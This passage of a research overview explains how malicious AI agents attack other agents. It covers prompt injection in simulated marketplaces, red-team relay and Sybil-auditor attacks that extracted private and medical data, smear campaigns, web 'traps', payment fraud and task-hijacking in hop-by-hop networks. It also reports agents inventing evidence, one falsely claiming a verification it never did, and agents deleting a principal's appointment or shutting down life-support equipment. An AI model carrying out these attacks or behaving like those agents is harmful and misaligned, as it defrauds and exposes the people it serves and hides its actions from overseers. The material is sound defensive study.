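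The attacking agents' models refused when their principal asked them directly to lie to another agent. But when the principal gave its own agent the false information as fact, the agent passed it on. This gets around refusal, one of the main safeguards that model providers offer. The agent doesn't know the information is false, so it has no reason to refuse, and its recorded reasoning would contain no plan to deceive. A test of the agent's honesty would therefore miss the fraud, because only the principal is being dishonest.

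The surviving records show two ways a victim can react. In one run, the professor's agent asked for verification and offered the student another time. In another, it deleted an existing appointment and booked the student's meeting. The deleted appointment was the professor's, so the agent could have asked him before acting.

An agent can also obstruct others by making excuses. Chugh and colleagues replaced one participant in a group meeting with an agent that answered promptly but always had a reason why its principal could not attend. In runs with three teaching assistants, where agents talked in separate pairs, the share that ended in a valid booking fell from 70% to 20% when all agents used GPT-5.4, and from 100% to 40% when the professor's agent used Opus. Part of the drop may reflect a stricter standard, since a booking counted in the attacked runs only if an honest agent had proposed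 the time. In one failed run, the professor's agent booked a slot, then cancelled it because the obstructive agent asked for a postponement. Nobody had told the professor's agent how many participants were enough or who could postpone the meeting, so a single plausible objection could stop it.

### Sales tactics in a simulated market

In a market, a manipulator has to draw customers away from competitors. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* tested how well agents resist this. Each simulated customer wanted one to three dishes or services, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating, and had an agent find and buy them. The researchers valued an order that met all these requirements at twice the average price of its items, and any other order at zero. A customer whose agent bought the wrong thing therefore lost the whole price.

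In the manipulation tests, a Mexican restaurant or a contractor inserted one of five kinds of text into its own description, which the customers' agents saw when they searched:

- invented awards and certificates
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- warnings that competitors were unsafe
- a prompt injection that posed as a system instruction to choose this business
- a stronger prompt injection that announced a false emergency at competing businesses

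An honest description served as the control. The researchers ran each experiment five times and counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulating business.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, and the manipulator typically received an average of less than one of the three payments. Gemini was more vulnerable to the false emergency in the restaurant market, where the average rose to 1.6. Prompt injection often redirected every payment when the customers' agents used GPT-4o or the small open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The two small models also paid more to businesses that invented awards or popularity. Another small model, Qwen3-14B, sent the manipulator very little money, but only because it usually failed to pay anyone.

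All the models favoured whichever business made the first offer, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases, and most almost never chose the third. Even Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant to persuasion, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A malicious agent could exploit this preference by replying faster than honest competitors, without persuading anyone. According to the paper, the three businesses in its related test of list position were identical. If they were also identical in the test of reply speed, customers lost nothing by taking the first offer, and the result shows only that the preference could be exploited.

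More search results also made some agents worse at shopping. When the number of results rose from three to one hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. An attacker who fills a directory with useless entries might therefore harm buyers even if nobody chooses those entries.

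The market was static, so customers' agents did not learn from a bad purchase and manipulators could not improve a text that had failed. A seller that rewrites its description after every lost sale would be a harder test, especially for the models that resisted these fixed texts.

### Manipulation spreading through a network

In the market, each customer's agent decided alone. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a platform where agents could influence one another over weeks. The attackers were red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

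More than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal, used the platform. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and a timer activated each agent every few minutes. They posted in a public forum, sent private messages, scheduled meetings, transferred money and traded goods. Agents could vote each other's contributions up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. The platform also required 30 minutes between posts and limited tool use. By the time of the attacks, the agents had been talking for weeks and had formed relationships and reputations.

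In one attack, the red-teamers sent a single message to one agent in a test group of six. It described a relay game in which each player looks up its principal's private wallet data, sends the data back and passes the message on. All six agents disclosed data and forwarded the message, each choosing the next recipient itself. After six steps the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for. It required only that the agents treat another agent's instruction as worth following, not that they believe anything false about the world.

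The attackers also organised a smear campaign without posting anything themselves. They got one agent to write in the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to vote for the post and add invented support. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that started it wrote 108 of them. Some agents made up further evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been looking for access permissions. One agent that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes. The human principal of the agent that started the thread had neither written nor approved the accusation, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attackers.

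Checking a claim did not always protect the victims. In a third attack, the red-teamers registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required no special permission. Each told the victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. This was a small Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as several participants, and it worked because the attacker also controlled the agents named as auditors. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with a report on five agents it had been corresponding with, including a summary of each conversation, the times and the number of messages. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed earlier interactions. A third ran a function that added the attackers' text to its system prompt, which turned the deception into a lasting hijacking. One agent claimed to have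 already completed the verification, but the system's logs did not support this.

The red-teamers obtained the most sensitive information through an intermediary. One agent had access to details of its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The red-teamers never wrote to this agent. They told a second agent that it was the first agent's "onboarding buddy" and should find out about its setup and report back. The second agent turned this into a friendly questionnaire in its own words. Over five messages the first agent disclosed all four items, and the second passed them to the red-teamers. The questions appeared to come from a helpful colleague and the intermediary's task looked routine, so neither agent could have noticed the theft from its own messages alone. Other agents passed summaries of private messages to the red-teamers or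 forwarded false security alerts to their human principals.

Microsoft Research gives no success rates for these attacks. It reports that "many" agents complied with the false auditors and that some resisted, but not how many agents the attackers approached or how the different models compared. The cases show that the attacks can work on agents with histories and reputations, but not how often, and a collection like this tends to give more room to attacks that worked.

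A related test by Chugh and colleagues suggests that using an intermediary can be much less reliable. A student's agent asked a mutual acquaintance's agent to host a gathering and invite a particular person, without revealing who was behind the invitation. The target accepted in 10% of runs with GPT-5.4 and in 20% when the intermediary used Opus 4.8. In every successful run with Opus, the intermediary revealed the student's involvement. The attack usually failed earlier, because the student's agent refused to send the request or the intermediary did not invite the target. The purpose was stalking, which the agents may have been more likely to refuse than a request to help a new colleague settle in.

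An attacker can also split a suspicious question into harmless ones. Chugh and colleagues had five students' agents each ask a professor's agent about one weekday and pass the answers to a sixth party, who tried to reconstruct the professor's whole schedule. This worked in 60% of runs when all agents used GPT-5.4 and in 30% when the professor's agent used Opus. The professor's agent gave away his availability and the names of his appointments in every run of both setups. The other attempts failed because the attacking agents made mistakes in reporting or recording what they had learned, so the lower figure for Opus doesn't show that it protected the calendar better.

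### Agents that resisted

Some agents on Microsoft's platform rejected the auditors' claims. One correctly objected that "a chorus is not a credential", since three accounts provide no more evidence than one if the same person controls them all. A few agents became cautious without specific instructions. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data.

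Another agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the most popular posts in the forum. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had previously succeeded. According to Microsoft Research, newer agents adopted its privacy norms before they had encountered the attacks. But the researchers had no comparable platform without the manifesto, so they could not measure how much of the added resistance it caused.

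The manifesto spread the same way as the smear. One agent wrote a persuasive post, votes made it more visible, and other agents repeated it. An attacker could use this process to spread a harmful norm, such as always cooperating with audits. The cautious agents made the network safer because their advice was good, but votes also promoted a false accusation.

### Traps in the surroundings

An attacker who manipulates the agents' environment does not need to join the network or know who the victim will be. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), coined the term "trap" for content in a web page or other digital resource designed to mislead or exploit an agent that reads it. The paper distinguishes six classes of trap according to the part of the agent or its environment that they affect.

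| Class of trap | What it affects | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | The agent reads text or signals that a person looking at the same page does not see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Wording, framing or selected facts lead the agent to the attacker's conclusion without giving it an order |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False records enter a database, the agent's own notes or the examples it learns from |
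| Behavioural control | Action | Material that the agent opens during its work contains orders |
| Systemic | Many agents together | A signal triggers reactions that are harmful in combination |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | The agent's output misleads its own overseer |

Content injection is possible because an agent often reads a page's underlying code, while a person sees only what the browser displays. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment by Verma and Yadav with 280 web pages, in which instructions placed in code that visitors do not see changed the agents' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. In a test called WASP, simple injections got agents to start following the attacker's instructions in up to 86% of scenarios, but agents completed the attacker's full goal much less often, so a reported success rate can depend heavily on which of these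 it counts.

Semantic manipulation is harder to detect because it needs no instruction. If a page calls a product the industry standard, an agent's summary will be more favourable, even if the agent has ignored every instruction on the page. Franklin and colleagues cite a study in which shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. In another, models judged the same text differently when the researchers changed its supposed author. These experiments measured biases rather than deliberate attacks, but an attacker could use these biases to make an agent favour one supplier over another.

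Traps that affect memory can last longer than those that affect perception. A few carefully written documents in a large database can determine what an agent answers on a chosen topic. *AI Agent Traps* cites an attack that poisoned a small share of an agent's memory or knowledge base and succeeded more than 80% of the time, with little effect on the agent's ordinary work. The attacker may not need access to the memory. Dong and colleagues planted false records through a series of conversations, because the agent saved what they told it. Similarly, in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, Ash saved a link to an editable constitution.

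Reported success rates for behavioural control vary widely. False notifications on a simulated phone misled agents in up to 93% of trials. In banking tasks, simple injections that asked for personal data succeeded about 20% of the time on average. These studies used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so their figures cannot show which class of trap is most dangerous.

The evidence is thinnest for the last two classes, which the paper describes as more theoretical. A systemic trap might use a false financial report to make many trading agents sell at once. The paper compares this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when one large automated sell order set off a rapid chain of trades between algorithms. It also cites attacks in which fake drivers on a navigation app caused the app to send real drivers into a traffic jam. Neither example involved language models. For traps aimed at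 human supervisors, the paper cites an incident report in which hidden text made summarising tools present ransomware commands as repair instructions. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin's more confident claim on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper calls one of the systemic traps, in which several agents assemble a harmful instruction from harmless fragments, "currently more hypothetical".

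An attacker can set many of these traps without owning a website. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests agents on copies of six services, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, chosen because they have many places where ordinary users can write, such as reviews, comments and profiles. An agent restricted to well-known websites can therefore still encounter text written by strangers. In an interview reported by Search Engine Journal, Tomašev said that people who gave agents access to wallets have already lost money to traps, but he did not identify a case.

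Scepticism about what a page claims gives only partial protection. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) gave several older models poisoned search results. Claude 3.5 noticed something odd and fell back on what it already knew. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 treated invented sources as authoritative. DeepSeek-V3 was uncertain about the material but still followed its references, and went further along them than the other models did. The researchers concluded that the habit of following references mattered more than whether the model believed what it read. An agent that pays for each search therefore gains little from doubting the results if it keeps searching.

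### Do stronger models resist better?

More capable models seem to resist crude manipulation better. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the models that ignored fake awards and false system instructions were generally more capable than those that fell for them. But prompt injection was a well-known problem by 2025, and developers had had time to train these models against it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of general ability, and the training may account for more of the improvement.

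The 2026 comparison between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 suggests the same thing, but less clearly than it first appears. When a student's agent lied to the professor's agent, the success rate fell from 100% to 20% once the professor used Opus, which is a large difference even for ten runs. When the professor's agent lied to the student's, the success rate fell to 30%, but Opus was the deceiver and GPT-5.4 was still the victim, so that result doesn't measure how well Opus resists deception.

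Newer models also remain vulnerable to subtler attacks. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra as agents in charge of a simulated habitat. Over several turns, the agents read material that could lead them to conclude for themselves that they should shut down equipment. A Grok 4.6 agent shut equipment down because it thought a test required this as a demonstration. One Astra agent that had received only the first part of the material replied that the material did not override the duty to keep people alive. In most of the shutdowns, the preceding text had not named any equipment or asked for any change. The agent supplied the harmful step itself, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests would have found nothing. An agent that reasons better may be harder to fool with a bad argument, but it is also better able to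 complete an argument the attacker left unfinished.

Chugh and colleagues expect attackers' agents to improve along with everyone else's. Even if victims keep pace, some deceptions could still work because they do not depend on a weakness in the victim's reasoning. The professor's agent could not tell from the message alone whether the other appointment had been cancelled, however capable its model. It needed to ask someone the attacker did not control. The victims of the false auditors also tried to check, but they asked only the other auditors.

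## How does a malicious agent take money, data and computing power?

The seller in the invoice fraud took $40 and a set of documents. A malicious agent could take other things from the same job, such as the spending power the importer has given her own agent, her passwords, records of earlier customers' work, and computing time that somebody else pays for. The opportunity usually arises when one party hands something over before it can check what it will get in return.

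### One job from request to payment

Suppose the importer tries another bookkeeper and gives her agent a budget of $60 and access to the folder of invoices. The agent finds a seller who asks $40, pays, and sends the documents. The seller's agent checks the domestic invoices itself and passes the foreign ones to a specialist's agent, promising $10 on completion. The specialist's agent returns its findings, and the seller's agent adds its own and reports back.

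| Step | What somebody hands over | Possible loss | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The importer instructs her agent | A budget and access to files | Misuse of delegated authority: the agent pays for things she never meant to allow | The importer |
| Her agent pays the seller | $40 | Payment without delivery | The importer |
| Her agent sends the invoices | Documents, perhaps a login | Theft of credentials and private data | The importer and her suppliers |
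| The specialist's agent does its part | Finished work | Work done for nothing | The specialist |
| The agents pass the task along | Use of their language models | Costs pushed onto others | Whoever pays for the models |

The order of payment determines which side bears the risk. Under x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a seller's server answers a request with a price, and the buyer's agent pays before it receives anything, so the buyer risks non-delivery. The specialist works before it gets paid, so it risks that the seller's agent takes the findings and never pays.

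No party to the job can rule out all these losses. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled x402, AP2 and two other protocols in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*. They point out that the user's intent, the agent's authority, the credentials, the payment and the delivery involve different parties at different stages, so no single message or participant can enforce all of them. For example, a payment service can confirm that $40 reached the right account, but not that anybody audited the invoices.

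### Money and the authority to spend it

A seller can cheat a buyer without disappearing with the money. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) simulates a payment system with twenty kinds of fraud. In six of them, the seller is exactly who it claims to be, so an identity check would find nothing wrong. Such a seller may charge more than it quoted, charge some buyers more than others, invent a fee, add charges one at a time, provoke the buyer into paying again, or deliver a cheaper version than the buyer paid for.

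The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, so a seller who overcharged by 30% would gain about a fifth of a cent each time and would need roughly 476,000 payments to make $1,000. But nobody is likely to investigate, because having a person review one payment costs 143 times as much as the payment. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI and released a fraud detector with the paper. They based the simulation partly on 1,068 real settlements, but a single agent made 82% of those payments, so other markets may look quite different.

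Buyers also lose money by accident. In the simulated traffic, about 20% of payments failed, the agents retried 70% of the failures, and 65% of the retries resulted in a duplicate payment because nothing marked them as repeats. About 9% of payments were therefore accidentally made twice. A seller who provokes retries on purpose produces much the same record.

In misuse of delegated authority, the attacker gets the buyer's own agent to spend money on something the buyer did not intend. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on fraudulent sites. One agent approved a 200-rouble activation payment to release a 100-rouble withdrawal. Another paid a non-refundable fee into a personal account to submit an application. Both had permission to make payments, and the site only had to present the fee as a necessary step in the task.

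After voicing a concern, the agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 episodes that involved a payment (23%). When the site requested credentials, card details or wallet access, they went ahead in only 3 of 360. Some agents treated the user's request as permission to accept the site's terms, while others treated it as a limit. Having an explicit budget was not clearly associated with whether an agent continued after raising a concern. A budget would still cap the loss, but an $8 fee would fall within most budgets.

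### How independent agents share a task

The specialist in the importer's job came in because the seller's agent decided to pass on part of the work. Laws and colleagues studied what a malicious agent can do in a network where all work travels this way. Other arrangements exist. Agents can post jobs on a shared board, or negotiate a plan together, which makes it harder for one agent to corrupt the plan but takes many more messages. In the hop-by-hop arrangement that Laws and colleagues attacked, there is no overall plan:

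1. The user sends the task to the agent whose advertised skills fit it best.
2. The agent's language model reads the task, the skills that neighbouring agents advertise, and a few similar tasks from its own memory. It decides which part to do itself and which agent should get the rest.
3. The agent sends its successor the original task, all the work completed so far and a description of what remains.
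4. The successor does the same, until an agent decides that nothing remains and returns the final answer to the user.

Passing a task from one agent to the next saves messages and lets the agents adapt as they go, but each agent depends on what the previous one passed on. A malicious agent can falsify the description of the task, the completed work or the remaining work, and the agents after it have no other copy to check against.

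The researchers ran their attacks on AgentNet, an experimental system of this kind, with teams of four agents. They used tasks from HiddenBench, which divides the necessary information among the agents so that none can solve a task alone. Each team practised on 20 tasks and then attempted 20 new ones five times each. One agent, chosen at random, was malicious. The agents ran on either OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol or Qwen3.8-27B-FP8, a smaller open-weight model. Without an attacker, teams solved 91% of the tasks with gpt-6.1-sol and 38% with Qwen.

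### Wrong answers

Five of the thirteen attacks aimed to make the team return a wrong answer.

| What the malicious agent does | Tasks spoiled, gpt-6.1-sol | Tasks spoiled, Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the user a wrong answer | 100% | 100% |
| Gets an honest agent to give a wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% |
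| Alters the list of completed work | 43% | 56% |

The two rates of 100% are unsurprising, since an agent that gives the final answer can make it wrong, and a team that solves the wrong task will not produce the answer it was asked for. The rates of 43% and 46% are better evidence of how resilient the gpt-6.1-sol teams are, because there the honest agents still had a chance to recover from the false information.

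All these percentages count only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent and the team had solved it without an attacker. With gpt-6.1-sol, 71% of the tasks that the team could otherwise solve reached the agent that gave wrong answers. It spoiled every task that reached it, so it spoiled 71% of the tasks that the team could otherwise solve. For the agent that altered the list of completed work, the same calculation gives 0.74 × 0.43, or about 32%.

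The Qwen figures are less certain. Only 38 runs had succeeded without an attacker, and the task reached the malicious agent in 50% to 66% of them, so each percentage is based on 19 to 25 runs. Qwen usually fails these tasks, so it might also have failed some of them on a second attempt with no attacker present.

A wrong answer takes little work to produce. When the malicious gpt-6.1-sol agent gave a wrong answer, the team finished in 40% of the usual time and its models read 30% of the usual amount of text. A dishonest seller who charges a fixed price would keep the money this saves.

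### Inflated bills, theft and sabotage

Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually charge more for output than for input. Four attacks made the team use more tokens or more time.

| What the malicious agent does | Input tokens, gpt-6.1-sol | Time, gpt-6.1-sol | Input tokens, Qwen3.8 | Time, Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the task to the least capable agent | 3.7× | 2.7× | 1.6× | 2.3× |
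| Keeps sending the task out and asking for it back | 3.5× | 2.4× | 2.3× | 2.1× |
| Pads the task with extra text | 7.7× | 1.3× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| Declares that all work must go through it | 5.8× | 2.7× | 4.1× | 3.2× |

The largest increase in tokens was 7.7 times, for gpt-6.1-sol under the task-padding attack. The largest increase in running time was 3.2 times, for Qwen under the self-appointed coordinator attack. An attack typically made gpt-6.1-sol read four or five times as much text and Qwen about twice as much. Running time more than doubled in six of the eight combinations.

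The padding figure depends mainly on how much text the attacker adds. Laws and colleagues had to use less padding with Qwen because they had limited how much text it could read at once, so Qwen's lower figure doesn't show that it resists the attack better. The gpt-6.1-sol teams still solved 74% to 84% of the tasks under these attacks, so a user would usually get a correct answer, and only the delay or the bill would suggest that something had gone wrong.

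Suppose a task normally costs $2 in tokens, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Padding would raise the bill to about $11.90, so the payer would lose about $9.90. The bill grows less than 7.7 times because only the input grew that much, while the output fell slightly. At the same prices, the coordinator attack would cost the payer about $7.90, and each of the other two between $4 and $5.

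This money goes to the company that provides the model, not to the attacker. Padding a stranger's task is therefore sabotage, which harms the victim whether or not the attacker gains, rather than theft, which transfers something of value to the attacker. A saboteur may still profit indirectly, for instance by driving customers away from a competitor. If the contract makes the user pay for all tokens, the user loses money, but if each agent has agreed to work for a fixed fee, the owners of the honest agents do.

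The same attack can become theft if the attacker is paid for each step. With gpt-6.1-sol, the malicious agent that kept asking for the task back stretched a job from about three steps to about 36. If it handled half of those steps and charged 5 cents for each, it would collect 90 cents for work that nobody needed. A wrong answer can also be theft if it comes from a paid seller, or sabotage if it comes from a rival who joined only to ruin the result.

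The distinction matters for defence because a thief has to earn more than the attack costs. A network could deter thieves by making the attack unprofitable, for example by holding back payment until the buyer has checked the work. A saboteur expects to spend money and would carry on, so the victim also needs a cap on what a single task may cost. Laws and colleagues measured only the damage to victims, so their results don't show whether any of these attacks would be profitable.

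### Passwords, prompts and stored work

An agent in a hop-by-hop network keeps records of earlier tasks to consult when a similar one arrives. These records may contain details of other customers' business. For example, a bookkeeping agent might retrieve a competitor's audit to decide how to handle the importer's, and a malicious partner could simply ask to see it.

Such requests often succeeded. When Laws and colleagues had a malicious agent ask one other agent for its stored tasks, gpt-6.1-sol disclosed 94% of the relevant ones and Qwen 55%. When the malicious agent asked every honest agent in turn, the figures were 93% and 55%. These percentages are averages of how closely the best recovered version of each stored task matched its original wording. As with the other attacks, they include only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent.

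The 94% is a share of the "relevant" records, meaning the few that an agent had retrieved because they resembled the current task, not of everything in its memory. But the attacker writes part of the text that determines which records the agent retrieves, so it might be able to obtain others by changing the subject of the task. Laws and colleagues did not test this. They found that AgentNet's published code let an agent read its neighbours' memories when it chose a successor, and they switched this off before the experiment. With the original code, an attacker might have been able to read those memories without asking for them.

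Qwen leaked less because it refused more often. When it complied, it handed over about as many records as gpt-6.1-sol. Qwen leaked more of its system prompt, disclosing 33% of the text compared with 1% for gpt-6.1-sol. The researchers suggest that gpt-6.1-sol's developer trained it to keep its system prompt secret. An attack that asked agents which model they ran on scored 66% and 52%, mostly because the agents named the right model family but often got the version wrong.

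The agents in *ScamWorld* were similarly uneven. When users had included a password, code or recovery phrase in their instructions, the agents never submitted it to a site, but they made a suspicious payment in many of the same tests. This may be because developers train models to protect obvious secrets, such as passwords and system prompts, whereas a record of last month's audit or an $8 fee looks like ordinary business. If so, an attacker is more likely to get customers' data by asking for it as part of the job than by asking for the login that protects it.

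### Work done for nothing

A malicious agent can also take other agents' computing power by getting them to work on its own problem. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) lists this as "stealing resources" in BAD-ACTS, a test that covers 238 harmful actions in five settings, including a travel agency, a software company and a medical debate. The researchers told one agent to keep its normal role while getting the others to perform a particular harmful action, which it could not perform itself. The attacker ran on the same model as its victims.

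In BAD-ACTS, stealing resources meant making the group of agents answer a question unrelated to the user's. In the published example, the attacker had to switch the group's debate from one medical question to another. The attacker received no money, but the user would have paid for the group's work on the attacker's question. BAD-ACTS had separate categories for unauthorised purchases and for the release of private information.

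| Model | Stealing resources | Unauthorised purchases | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 87% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 69% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 | 100% | 78% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 73% | 52% |
| Mistral Nemo | 67% | 29% | 52% |
| Command-R | 67% | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 78% | 52% |

The rates in the first column are less informative than they seem. They are all multiples of a third, which suggests that the category contained one test case that the researchers ran three times. If so, the difference between 67% and 100% would be a single run. The researchers also gave each agent the attacker's role in turn and counted a success if any of them succeeded. For stealing resources, the average attacker succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 33% on Llama 3.1 8B.

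This attack never succeeded against Qwen3, whichever agent was the attacker. Across all harmful actions in the debate setting, attackers succeeded 13% of the time against Qwen3 and 44% to 74% against the other models. Nöther and colleagues attribute Qwen3's strong results in debates to its training in step-by-step reasoning. But in the travel agency, attackers succeeded against Qwen3 95% of the time, the highest rate among the eight models. Its resistance to this attack is therefore weak evidence that it would protect a user's money.

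Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. The attacker also became more capable whenever the victims did, so the worse results may be due to a stronger attacker rather than to capable agents being easier to exploit. Testing one fixed attacker against several different victims could separate the two effects.

The attacker's success also depended on its role in the group. In the software company, an attacker acting as chief executive got the programmer to comply in 83% of cases, while one acting as designer got it to comply in 22%. The other agents expect a chief executive to assign work, so an odd request from one may look normal. On an open network, a buyer's agent has a similar advantage over the agents it hires.

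The task-rewriting attack of Laws and colleagues, which was tested on newer models, comes close to stealing resources, because an agent that replaces the user's task with its own gets its successors to work for it. The replacement spoiled every task it reached with both gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8. In the hop-by-hop network, the successors received only the rewritten task, so better reasoning could not have told them what the user had asked, whereas agents in a debate have seen the user's question and can notice when somebody changes it. The result therefore doesn't show that Qwen became easier to mislead between versions.

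Results like these are still hard to compare across studies. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that researchers had heavily tested attacks through user requests and tools but largely neglected attacks through messages between agents. It also found few measures other than attack success rate that allow comparison. A success rate counts a diverted question and an emptied account equally, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain.

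### Where hard bargaining ends and theft begins

Suppose a bookkeeper lists an audit at $40 and charges the importer's agent $52. Srivastava and Paul would count this as fraud if nothing justified the increase. But prices also change for honest reasons. In their simulated honest traffic, 14.6% of purchases cost at least 15% more than quoted, and one cost more than twice its quote. An observer who saw only the payment could not tell an overcharge from an ordinary price change.

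The seller's best defence is that the importer chose to send an agent with authority to agree to a price. Buyers and sellers may ask for any price and keep their limits private, and a market could hardly function if every poor deal counted as theft. The importer could have set a lower budget or used a better agent. If the agent saw the price of $52 and accepted it, the seller took nothing without consent. The same defence applies to an extortionate player in a repeated game, who tells no lies and leaves the partner free to refuse.

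The case against the seller is that an agent's consent may not mean much. Some agents take the first offer they get, and one paid 200 roubles to get 100. A seller who designs an offer around such a habit knows that the importer would refuse it if she saw it. Blaming her for using a weak agent is like blaming a customer for sending a child to the shop. Her informed consent is what counts, and she may never learn what her agent accepted.

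Each argument is right, but about different cases. A seller owes the buyer the truth about the price and what the buyer will get. Adding a fee after payment violates this duty, and so does delivering a cheaper service than the one agreed. But the seller doesn't have to disclose its costs, so charging a high price that it states before payment is hard bargaining, even if a cleverer agent would have found a better price. The hardest cases involve a true statement that exploits a known defect in the buyer's agent. The law often protects people who cannot judge a contract for themselves, but it is less clear that a company deserves the same protection when it chose a cheap model to do its buying.

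Free-riding raises a similar problem. The rules of the hop-by-hop network let an agent pass on a whole task without doing any work itself. Finding a good specialist is a useful service, and the agent can reasonably charge for it, as a human broker would. But the agent cheats the user if it takes a fee for expert work and passes the task to the least capable agent it can find. An honest agent with poor judgement might make the same choice, so the difference lies in what the agent promised and what its operator intended.

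Buyers can free-ride as well. Suppose ten bookkeepers each offer to check twenty invoices for free, and the importer's agent divides her two hundred invoices among them, so she pays nothing for the whole audit. In her defence, each seller offered the sample as advertising, knew that many people would not come back, and received no false information. The sellers could reply that they meant the samples for possible customers, and that they can't afford to offer them once software can collect all of them in a minute. But they can withdraw the offer or ask for a deposit, so it is hard to call the importer a thief. She would be one if her agent used ten different names to get a single bookkeeper to check all two hundred invoices.

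## What does an attacker gain by running many agents?

An attacker can profit from running many agents when a network mistakes each account for a different participant. Once one malicious agent works, running another takes little more than a new account and a copy of the prompt. With enough agents, the attacker can outvote honest ones and replace accounts that have gained a bad reputation. An attack can also spread through agents that other people own and pay for.

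### More votes

Asking several parties the same question is a common precaution against a liar. The importer's agent could send each invoice to three bookkeepers and accept any result that at least two of them return. Suppose the directory lists ten honest bookkeepers and one swindler. The swindler's agent can't win because it has at most one of the three votes. But if he registers nineteen more agents that all return the same false result, he owns 20 of the 30 entries. If the importer's agent then picks three bookkeepers at random, at least two will belong to the swindler about 75% of the time. Splitting the invoices among three bookkeepers so that none sees them all can also fail, because all three will belong to the swindler about 28% of the time.

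This is a Sybil attack. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked whether a network can prevent it without a central authority that confirms who is who. Participants then have only two ways to tell whether two strangers are different parties. They can test the strangers themselves, or take the word of others they have already accepted. A test has to demand something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

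- An attacker with ρ (rho) times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, because the weakest must also be able to pass the test.
- If a participant tests strangers one after another, a single attacker can pass as any number of them by reusing the same resources.
- If the word of q accepted participants is enough to admit a stranger, q attackers can admit as many fake participants as they like.
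- If honest participants don't coordinate the times of their tests, even an attacker with minimal resources can get one identity for every q honest participants, by showing each group of q a different name.

Suppose a network has 100 honest participants and requires five of them to vouch for each newcomer. If the participants test newcomers at different times, an attacker with no more resources than anyone else can obtain 20 identities. A network that can tolerate a third of its identities being hostile could then tolerate only a sixtieth of its actual participants being hostile.

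These results are proofs, so they hold however well the agents reason. They hold even in the friendly network Douceur assumed, where every message arrives. Differences in resources are a particular problem for AI agents, because a puzzle that an agent on an old laptop can solve will barely slow down somebody who rents a data centre. Vouching is no safer, because an attacker's agents can vouch for each other, as the false auditors on Microsoft's platform did when they confirmed one another's story. Douceur concluded that a large network needs some authority over identities, though it can be implicit, such as the organisation that hands out internet addresses.

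The rule for Lamport's generals, which requires more than two thirds of them to be loyal, does not solve the problem either. Computer scientists usually write it as

n ≥ 3f + 1,

where n is the total number of participants and f is the number that may behave arbitrarily. The reason is easiest to see in a network where messages can arrive late. Since f participants may never answer, the others have to act on n − f answers. But the missing answers may come from honest participants who are merely slow, so up to f of the answers that did arrive may be false. The honest answers outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

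Ten honest agents can therefore withstand four fake ones, because agreement then requires 13 participants and there are 14. With a fifth fake agent, agreement requires 16 and there are only 15. A thousand honest agents can likewise withstand 499 fake ones but not 500. Registering 500 fake agents would cost the attacker $500 at a dollar each, and nothing where registration is free.

Signatures relax the one-third bound, but an attacker can create a valid signing key for every fake agent, and whoever holds the most keys still wins a majority vote. A group of language models may also fail well before a third of its agents are fake, since a single stubborn agent was enough to cause failure in Abedini and colleagues' experiments.

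### Fresh names

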